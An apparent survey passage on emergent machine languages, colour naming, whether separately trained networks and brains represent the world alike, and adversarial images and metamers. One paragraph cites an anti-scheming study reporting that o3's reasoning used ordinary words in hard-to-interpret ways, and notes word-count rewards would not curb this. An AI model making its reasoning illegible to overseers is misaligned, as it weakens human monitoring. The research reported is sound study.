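Efficient colour-naming systems also need not be human-like. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 systems by picking a few colours at random as centres and naming the other colours after nearby centres. All 800 were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency and tended to be more efficient than human languages, but 38% were unlike any language in the survey. A network can therefore be efficient without finding human categories, and the networks in the 2021 study developed categories that only partly matched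 human ones.

### What the networks were missing

People have limited memories, take turns at speaking and listening, and pass their language on to new learners. The networks' languages may differ from ours because the networks lack these pressures, but the evidence is better for some pressures than for others.

Limits on memory and vocabulary have had mixed results. Tight limits made the languages compositional in Kottur's small world of 64 objects. In principle, a compositional language needs only as many possible messages as there are objects, but in the larger worlds of the 2020 study, networks generally needed several times that many to learn to communicate, about six times on average. Tightening the limit in those worlds made learning fail before a compact, compositional language emerged. A limit may work better as part of the training goal. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication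 via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalising complexity, while rewarding networks for success and for being informative, brought their languages closer to human ones.

The effect of taking turns is harder to assess because none of the experiments on message length and colour varied it separately. One network always spoke and the other always listened. Someone who does both has a reason to prefer a language that is easy to produce and understand. But swapping roles would not make long messages any harder for a network to send, so turn-taking alone would probably not produce short words.

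The evidence is strongest for transmission to new learners. In the 2020 study, Chaabouni and colleagues froze trained speakers and paired each with new listeners that had to learn its language. The more compositional the language, the faster the new listeners learned it. The correlation was 0.87 for listeners with the original design, 0.71 for smaller ones, and 0.35 for ones with a different architecture. If new listeners keep arriving, compositional languages should be more likely to survive, although the experiment didn't run long enough to show this.

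Carlsson and colleagues did follow colour names over many generations. Each new speaker learned from 300 examples produced by the previous one, then played a colour game with a new listener, and then produced examples for the next generation. The researchers also tried each half of the process alone:

| Process | Resulting colour systems |
|---|---|
| Transmission only | Often too simple; about 6% used one word for every colour |
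| Communication only | Often more complex than any in the survey |
| Both | Within the human range, and closer to human languages than random efficient systems were |

New learners see only some of the examples, so they tend to simplify what they learn, while the game penalises systems that are too vague. The researchers started the full process from efficient systems unlike any human language, meaning those at a distance of 0.29 or more from the nearest human system, where 0 means identical. The average distance fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

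Three-word systems are especially informative because the theoretical optimum differs from the systems found in human languages. Most of the networks' three-word systems resembled the human ones, and a smaller group resembled the optimum. The human system may be easier to reach when a language is passed from one learner to the next. If so, the networks' systems resemble human ones because both developed through a similar process, not because the task has one best answer.

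### Colour names in language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked whether language models share this tendency toward efficient categories. They first had 39 models name the survey's colours in English. Larger instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) generally came closest to English speakers, but many models did badly. Even a close match would not have shown that a model reached these categories independently, because the models were trained on a great deal of English.

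In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the English words with made-up ones such as "tovo" and "feglu", assigned to colours at random. They gave a model some examples, had it name all 330 samples, and used some of its answers as the examples for the next round. The prompts gave each colour as three numbers called "features" and never mentioned colour.

All four models in this experiment turned the random labels into categories that were more efficient and more like those of human languages. Most of the improvement happened within about four rounds. Gemini 2.0 produced systems across the whole human range of complexity, while the other three settled on simpler ones.

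Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias toward efficiency and are not just imitating their training data. The made-up words rule out copying the English names directly. But the three numbers were the standard red, green and blue values that computers use, which are common in online text, so a model could have identified them as colours or at least grouped them using patterns learned from that text. In the English test, all the models performed poorly when the researchers switched to the coordinates designed to match human vision.

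The researchers also gave Gemini circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It had trouble when given pairs of numbers describing the circles, but formed increasingly regular categories when given pictures. The researchers suggest this is because no online text would connect such numbers with anything visible. Some of the success with colour may therefore come from human text, which would make it partly a case of shared ancestry.

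### Larger groups

Most of the network experiments used only two agents at a time, and pairs of people don't converge reliably either. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021), 1,480 people named unfamiliar shapes that changed gradually from one into another. In each round, a speaker typed a label of up to six letters for one of three shapes, and a partner had to pick that shape. People played either with one fixed partner or with changing partners from a group of up to 50.

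Separate pairs shared only 6% of their labels, compared with 50% for separate groups of 50. The large groups also drew similar boundaries between categories. According to the researchers, several people in a large group will independently suggest a label that often comes to mind, such as "crab", and once enough people use it, the rest adopt it. In a pair, an unusual label has a much better chance of surviving.

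Large groups could also adopt less common labels. In six groups of 24, the researchers planted people who used "sumo" for shapes that others called "crab". The planted players made up 37% of each group, and all six groups adopted their labels. So the agreement between large groups came from what most people happened to think of first. The participants were all US residents and native English speakers, so they shared much of that starting point. Groups of language models can also settle on shared names, as a later section describes.

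### When machine reasoning drifts from human language

Language models start out with human language, but later training can move them away from it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model, R1-Zero, to reason without giving it human examples of reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages.

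When DeepSeek trained the next model, R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This reduced language mixing but slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero's reward had left out readability, much as the signalling game left out brevity, and in both cases adding the missing term brought the language closer to what people use.

Mixing languages may also help the model. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found that forcing a model to reason in one language made it less accurate on mathematics problems. If mixing does help, some of the drift helps the model answer correctly, and a consistency reward works against that.

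A model's reasoning can also drift from ordinary usage while staying in one language. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 used ordinary English words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" in its reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret. A reward that counts English words would not discourage this.

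## Do separately trained neural networks represent the world alike?

Networks that learn separately often treat the same things as similar, even when one learned from photographs and the other from text, and more capable networks match more closely. The degree of similarity they assign to those things matches much less. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. Later studies support a narrower claim, and most of the networks they compared learned from data that people produced.

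### Comparing networks with different coordinates

A network's representation of a photograph is a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer. Comparing two networks' lists number by number can't show whether they represent the photograph alike, because the order of the units is arbitrary. If you shuffled the units in a layer and rearranged their connections to match, the network would behave exactly as before. Networks can also spread the same information over different combinations of units.

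Researchers get around this by comparing relations between items. They check, for example, whether a cat and a dog are close together in both networks. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the *k* items closest to each item in each network and counts how many the networks have in common:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*

Here *n* is the number of items, and *A*(*i*) and *B*(*i*) are the sets of *k* nearest neighbours of item *i* in the two networks.

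Suppose network A places five items along a line, with the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3, the car at 7 and the bus at 8. In network B, size matters more, so the cat is at 0, the dog at 2, the car at 10, the horse at 13 and the bus at 17. With *k* = 2, the neighbours are:

| Item | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, car | ½ |
| Dog | cat, horse | cat, car | ½ |
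| Horse | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 |
| Car | bus, horse | horse, bus | 1 |
| Bus | car, horse | horse, car | 1 |

The average is 0.6, which is barely better than chance. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated networks would still share half of their nearest neighbours on average. In general, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1).

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items, and also how similar they are. In its simplest version, you first subtract the average position from every item. The similarity of two items is then the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. This gives a table of similarities *K* for one network and *L* for the other, and CKA measures how well the tables match:

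CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.72 in the example. Although this is higher than the other measure's score, the two can't be compared directly because their chance levels differ. Huh and colleagues consider CKA too strict for their purposes, since it may not matter exactly how different a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are.

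A third method, stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Researchers train a simple layer to connect them and leave the rest unchanged. If the combined network still does its task well, the later layers can evidently use the other network's representation. The connecting layer has to be simple, because a powerful one might do much of the task itself.

### From matching units to a shared model of reality

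In *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early attempt at such a comparison, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random starting parameters. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some units had an almost exact counterpart and others had no close one.

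Groups of units matched better across networks than single units did. For example, one network might use six units to encode faces and another five. The sixth unit would have no match, even though both networks encoded the same information.

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, that networks with different designs, training goals and data are also converging. They named it after Plato, who compared what we perceive to shadows of an ideal reality. Among the 78 image networks they compared, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also cite evidence that networks resemble the brain, which the next section examines.

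Their most surprising comparison was between vision models and language models. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. For each image, they found its 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured how many image-caption pairs appeared in both sets. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models.

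Yet the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Chance alone would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers, but searching all the layers for the best match, as the researchers did, raises that level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

They propose three mechanisms that could make networks converge:

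- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities.
- If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to get close to it.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones.

If only one representation works for many tasks at once, it is a forced solution. A preference for simplicity is a shared inductive bias, so it could make networks agree even when other representations would have worked as well.

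Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. In the best possible network of this kind, the similarity between observations *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

This quantity is large when *a* and *b* occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose every event produces exactly one image and one description. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do, so a network trained on images and one trained on text would learn the same similarities.

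Real images and descriptions don't match one to one. No caption conveys everything about watching a total eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. In line with this, Huh and colleagues found that language and vision models had more similar representations when the captions were more detailed.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher scores by chance. One reason is that their layers usually have more coordinates, so more of them happen to line up even when the networks are unrelated. With *d* coordinates and *n* items, the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem, because its chance level depends only on *k* and *n*.

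Larger networks also tend to have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. The more pairs they try, the better the best accidental match will be.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with the right images. They then repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, to see what scores chance could produce. They converted each real score *s* into

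*s*′ = max[(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

where τ is a threshold that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. If τ were 0.04, for example, a score of 0.16 would become 0.125.

The table gives the correlation between each measure and the language model's capability. A high correlation means that more capable language models matched the vision models more closely.

| Measure | What has to match | Before correction | After correction |
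|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | the overall arrangement of the items | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | which items are close | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the trend disappeared for measures that use the whole arrangement, but the trend in nearest neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues also found no agreement, after correction, on the distances between nearby items. They therefore propose that networks are converging only on which items are near each other, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is still compatible with some broader convergence. These results also come from a single set of about a thousand images.

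### Which items are close, and how close

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local neighbourhoods converge. It points out that CKA, unlike nearest-neighbour overlap, covers the whole arrangement and depends on the size of the similarities, so it might show little convergence for either reason.

They therefore created a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. It uses each network's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the shortest total length that lets you get from any item to any other. A tree connecting *n* items always has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. In the five-item example, network A links cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–car and car–bus, while network B links cat–dog, dog–car, car–horse and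 horse–bus. Two of the four links match, so the score is 0.5.

You et al. applied this measure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same correction for chance as Gröger et al. The two models in every pair agreed more than chance would predict, and larger models generally agreed more. The results closely followed those for nearest neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

That close match is less surprising than it looks, because an item's link to its nearest neighbour is always part of the minimum spanning tree, and such links make up more than half of any tree. The new measure therefore depends heavily on the same local relations as the old one. It shows some similarity in how the neighbourhoods connect, but it is weak evidence that the networks share the same overall arrangement.

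You and colleagues then added distances to both measures. They gave each link that two networks had in common a weight of

*w* = exp(−|log *D*ᴬ − log *D*ᴮ| / *t*)

where *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling to make them comparable, and *t* is the tolerance. With *t* = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for about 39% of a perfect match. The table shows how much of the original score remained.

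| Tolerance *t* | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The advantage of larger models shrank as the test became stricter. This matters more than the drop in scores, which any stricter test would cause. The two studies agree that networks are converging on which items are close together, but much less on the distances between them.

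### Why networks might agree on neighbours

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation. They suppose that each thing has a few attributes from a long common list, and that a network represents the thing by adding up a direction for each attribute:

*f*(*x*) = *A*(*z* ⊙ *m*) + η

In this formula, *z* records which attributes *x* has, *m* gives the weight of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. *A* contains the directions that the network uses for the attributes, and η is error. Only *z* is the same for every network. A cat and a dog share many attributes, so they will be close in any good network. Their exact distance depends on the weights and directions, which differ between networks.

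To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, a method described below, to extract likely attributes from a range of image and text models. Nearest-neighbour overlap was usually higher for the extracted attributes than for the original representations, especially between image models and text models. The theory predicts this, but the largest model tested had only about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

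They also found that text models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. They attribute the lower agreement on rare words to error, because a network with few examples of a word can't represent it accurately. But common words are also the most likely to appear in texts that both models were trained on, so shared data might produce the same pattern.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt the explanation that Huh and colleagues derived from their idealised world. That explanation covers networks that learn which observations occur together, and it is less clear how it applies to language models. Photographs and text may also differ in what occurs together. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, although nearly every photograph of one shows it.

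### Learning to predict the same environment

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether such models become alike when they learn the same environment from different inputs. They attached a new network, the predictor, to each of several existing vision networks, which they kept fixed. The predictors had similar designs and learned the same five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze or handling a rope.

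The results suggest that the predictors developed some of their agreement through learning, rather than simply passing it on from the vision networks, which already agreed to some extent. Early in training, the predictors usually agreed less than the vision networks feeding them. Their agreement then often rose again as they learned, although it did not keep rising with much longer training.

Predictors attached to ResNet, an older type of vision network, stayed different from the rest. The researchers attributed this to ResNet's architecture, but the ResNet-based model was also much worse at some tasks. When pushing an object, it succeeded 26% of the time, while the others succeeded at least 68% of the time. It may have stayed different because it had not learned the environment well.

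The researchers also stitched predictors together, joining the first three layers of one to the last three of another with small trained adapters. The predictors were originally attached to the vision networks DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE.

| First half | Second half | Success in the maze | Success in a harder navigation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
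| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

All the combinations worked fairly well in the maze. In the harder task, those that used the MAE-based model's early layers failed almost every time. That model was also the weakest of the three when it did this task on its own. Its early layers may have lacked information that the others' later layers needed, which an adapter couldn't supply because it only translates the information it receives.

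### Shared data and a shared reality

Networks may agree because they learned about the same world, or because they learned from the same records of it. The second explanation could account for more of the agreement in some comparisons than in others. The second row comes from a 2015 study by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, which Huh and colleagues describe.

| Comparison | Training data | Could shared data explain the agreement? |
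|---|---|---|
| The four image classifiers of 2015 | the same photographs | Yes |
| Two stitched image networks | one set of photographs of objects, another of places | Not directly |
| Language models and other text models | text, much of it probably the same | Yes |
| Language models and vision models | text for one, images for the other | Not directly, except for vision models that also learned from captions |
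| Predictors in world models | the same simulated tasks | Yes |

Comparisons between vision models and language models are the best evidence that networks can develop similar representations without training on the same data. Huh and colleagues found more similarity to language models in CLIP, a family of vision models trained on captioned images, but they also found it in other vision models.

Even these models have a less direct common source, because people choose what to photograph and write about, and they tend to find the same things worth recording. A vision model and a language model may both place dogs near cats partly because people keep both as pets, and so photograph and describe them in similar settings. The language and vision models in the 204 pairs were also all transformers, so a shared inductive bias could explain some of their agreement.

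*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a more basic objection, which would apply even if the networks had only the world in common. It draws on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor described. Suppose a brain state normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light can also cause it. Knowing what causes the state doesn't settle whether it represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Similarly, measures of alignment show that two networks organise their inputs in similar ways, but not what either network represents.

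Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a much weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They suggest looking at how a network uses its internal states, since what a state represents may depend on what the rest of the system does with it. Their objection means that nobody can infer one underlying reality from alignment scores alone, but it doesn't refute the more modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks converge on a statistical model of their observations.

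### Looking for the same features

Networks can agree about neighbours without dividing the world into the same concepts. Single units are a poor guide to a network's concepts because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a network's activity by combining a few directions, or features, from a list of thousands. Many features have a clear meaning, such as one that responds to percentage signs.

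Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether this method gives the same list of features twice. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They then found the best overall matching between the two sets of features. They counted a feature as shared if the direction used to detect it and the direction used to rebuild the layer's activity both matched it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1.

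Only 42% of the features were shared in Pythia, a small language model, and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. These were not all noise, because some had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Both autoencoders were applied to the same network, so these differences come from the method. If researchers compared two networks and found that only 30% of their features matched, they couldn't conclude that the networks had different concepts, because two analyses of a single network can differ just as much.

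The result also depends on the type of autoencoder. Older designs gave more stable lists. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with smaller autoencoders found more than 90% of features in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a great deal.

More data also helps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of activity from a language model with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet autoencoders trained on far less than the full data could rebuild the model's activity almost as well. Many different lists of features therefore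 look like roughly equivalent options for describing the same activity.

The lists may still have more in common than the number of matching features suggests. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that change from run to run tend to fall within the same groups of directions. Different runs may divide such a group differently, much as the image classifiers of 2015 used different units to encode the same information. The stable features also account for most of the reconstruction of the network's activity.

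Using a single list for several networks avoids mismatched lists. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on activity from four language models, translated into a common space. When two models received the same text, they shared about 24 of their 32 most active features. The result was similar for a fifth model that the autoencoder had not been trained on. This is much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the translation was designed to align the models, and language models learn from much of the same text.

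## Do neural networks represent the world as people do?

Neural networks and human brains respond to pictures and sentences in partly similar ways, and the match usually improves with training before leveling off. But separately trained networks also share errors that people don't make. A change to a photograph that is too slight for a person to notice can cause several networks to misclassify it, so agreement between networks doesn't guarantee that they process images as people do.

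### Comparing networks with brain scans

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 networks with fMRI scans of four people looking at photographs. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The 594 vision networks received the same photographs, and the 36 language models received captions. The study compared each network with 180 brain regions using CKA, which checks whether two systems treat the same items as similar. A network's score was its average over the best-matching 5% of regions.

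Networks that did better on standard tests matched the brain more closely, with diminishing returns. The correlation between test performance and brain match was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision networks. Model size accounts for part of the trend. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, a poster on the same work by Shen, Zhao and colleagues, reports that the correlations fell to 0.54 and 0.31 after controlling for size.

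The poster also reports that the best language models reached the noise ceiling, the highest score that random variation in the scans allows, in 88% of regions. But the models were given only captions, which leave out most of what was in the photographs people saw. Reaching the ceiling therefore probably reflects the limits of the scans and the measure as much as the quality of the models.

The match appeared early in training. Vision networks reached about 85% of their best brain-match score after a fifth of their training, and language models levelled off after about a tenth, well before their test results stopped improving. Earlier brain match helped predict later performance in 9 of 10 tests, while earlier performance helped predict later brain match in 3 of 10. Shen and colleagues first suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step toward high performance. The later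 conference abstract of *Alignment between Brains and AI* calls them only an early "correlate of learning", which fits the evidence better, because a measure that rises early in training will tend to predict one that rises later, whether or not the first causes the second.

Most researchers instead measure the match by fitting a formula, much like a probe, that predicts the brain's response to an image or sentence from the network's activity. They then test the formula on new items, and the correlation between the predicted and measured responses is the network's brain score. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies of language models and brain scans, 22 of which used this kind of method. Larger and more capable models usually scored higher, and the reviewers conclude that models and brains are converging.

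Two of the studies they describe suggest that scale matters less than it appears to from the raw scores. As with CKA, a larger network can score higher just because it has more coordinates. When Lin and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same shape, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, scored nearly as high as models trained on billions.

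Vision networks also reach a limit in how closely they match the brain. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 of them with eight sets of brain recordings from people and macaques. Adding training data improved the match more than adding parameters did, but both gains levelled off. With little training, a network modelled on the visual cortex did much better than vision transformers, but with more training the transformers caught up and could overtake it. The match therefore seems to depend more on the task and the data than on a brain-like design.

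Neural networks also resemble brains partly because they are trained on the kinds of scenes people see. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on different kinds of images. Networks trained on photographs of such scenes matched brains more closely than those trained on the same number of satellite images or pictures of cells.

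### What a brain score can miss

In Gokce and colleagues' study, scores improved most when the formula that translates between network and brain was fitted to more brain recordings. Fitting the formula doesn't change the network, so a higher score can mean a better translation rather than a more brain-like network.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 short videos. In almost every brain region, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did. Yet these networks differed in architecture, training data and goal, so the test could not show which of them worked most like a brain.

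The researchers therefore added a second test, which compared the pattern of scores across several brain regions. For example, one region of a person's brain might predict three regions of another person's brain with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. A network layer that scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 predicts the first of those three regions equally well, but its overall pattern is different. The brain regions' patterns were very stable from person to person, and even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them.

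### Changes that fool networks but not people

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. The attacker works out how each pixel affects the network's answer, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. The picture still looks the same to a person. An image made to fool one network often fools others, including networks with different architectures and training examples.

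Many researchers had regarded such errors as flukes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were using real patterns in the data that people don't notice. Let *y* be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a feature *f*(*x*) be any number computed from the image *x*. The feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

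which means that it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

Suppose the first average is 0.3 for some faint texture, and the attacker can lower it by 0.5. The texture helps classify ordinary photographs, but under attack the average becomes −0.2 and the texture indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such features.

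To test this idea, the researchers altered each training image slightly until a network put it in a different class, then labeled it with that class. If the network now classified a picture of a dog as a cat, they labeled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would get 10% right.

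| Training images | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered so that each class always got the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row. A person who learned from pictures in which every dog was labeled "cat" would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The networks still did far better than guessing, so they must have learned from the faint changes.

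This also explains why one altered image can fool many networks. If the same faint patterns predict the labels in everyone's data, separately trained networks are likely to find them. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images, the ones that learned the most were also the ones most often fooled by the original network's adversarial images. The networks agree because they solved the same task, but it only required them to label photographs accurately, not to use the features that people use.

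*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that exploit patterns in the data from those that exploit a flaw in one network's weights. People can also pick up on some of the changes. In an experiment described in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people guessed which label a computer would give such images and did well above chance on most of them, though this doesn't show that they would make the same mistakes themselves.

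### Images that look alike only to a network

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made images that a network processes in nearly the same way as a real photograph but that look completely different to a person. These images, called metamers, are the opposite of adversarial images, which look unchanged to a person but change the network's response. To make each metamer, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced the same activity in one of the network's layers as the photograph did.

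People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise those made from early layers. They did little better than chance on those made from the last layers, many of which looked like noise, though the networks still classified these correctly. The same happened with networks trained without labels and networks trained to recognise spoken words. Three of the first five vision networks tested ranked in the top four on a leading brain-score benchmark at the time, so a high brain score did not prevent the problem.

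Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered images with their correct labels, made metamers easier to recognise, but those from the late layers were still much harder to recognise than ordinary photographs.

Other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise. This suggests that metamers mostly reveal what is peculiar to one network, whereas adversarial images often exploit features that networks share. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading. Metamers made for a single network were unrecognisable, but those made to satisfy several networks at once could look natural. The differences between images that several networks all ignore may therefore be closer to those that people ignore.

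The results also depend on how researchers search for images that a network treats as equivalent. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method, and other networks could recognise the resulting images far more easily than metamers. Metamers are therefore not typical of everything a network treats as the same. They still show that networks differ from people, because a network that ignored only what people ignore would have no metamers that people couldn't recognise. Nobody can run the same search on a person, since brain scans don't show neural activity in enough detail.

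### Training networks on human judgments

If networks don't develop human-like representations by themselves, researchers can train them to. Gokce and colleagues trained networks partly to predict brain recordings, which raised their brain scores moderately. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used people's judgments of similarity instead. In their main test, a person sees three images and picks the odd one out. A network can do the same by finding the two images it represents as most similar. If *S*ₐᵦ is the similarity of images *a* and *b*, the probability that it pairs them is

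exp(*S*ₐᵦ) / Σ exp(*S*)

where the sum covers all three pairs. With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The researchers began with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. They adjusted one network, the teacher, so that its probabilities matched how often people would choose each answer. They then used the teacher's answers on ten million new sets of three images to retrain other networks.

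They tested the networks on three kinds of new human judgments. In the first, all three images came from very different categories. In the second, all three came from the same category, and in the third, two shared a category and one did not. The table shows how often the networks chose the same image as most people. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

| Images | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
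|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The retrained networks could score higher than people because the majority's answer is easier to match than an individual's.

The networks had differed most from people in broad categories. One network had placed lizards near some plants and fruits, probably because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Retraining moved the lizards closer to other animals. Retraining also helped with practical tasks. When networks had to learn new categories from one example each, they improved in 32 of 40 cases.

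The networks also became more like one another because they had all learned from the same human answers.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned from both text and images. These models matched people's judgments about as well as the better vision networks did before retraining, or slightly better, but much less well than the retrained networks. Learning from a great deal of human language had not closed the gap with people for these two models, though newer ones may have narrowed it. A perfect match is not necessarily the right aim, since people's judgments differ between individuals and cultures and are sometimes wrong.

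### Looking at several resolutions at once

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to bring networks closer to people without using human judgments. To imitate how people see objects from many distances and with constant small eye movements, they gave a network four copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4, with added noise and small shifts. They also combined predictions from several layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves the earlier ones unaffected.

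They reported that the network classified 72% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a standard set of attacks, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The changes needed to fool it also began to look like the attacker's target class. To get a picture classified as a cat, an attacker had to add something cat-like. This suggested that the network had come to rely on the same features as people.

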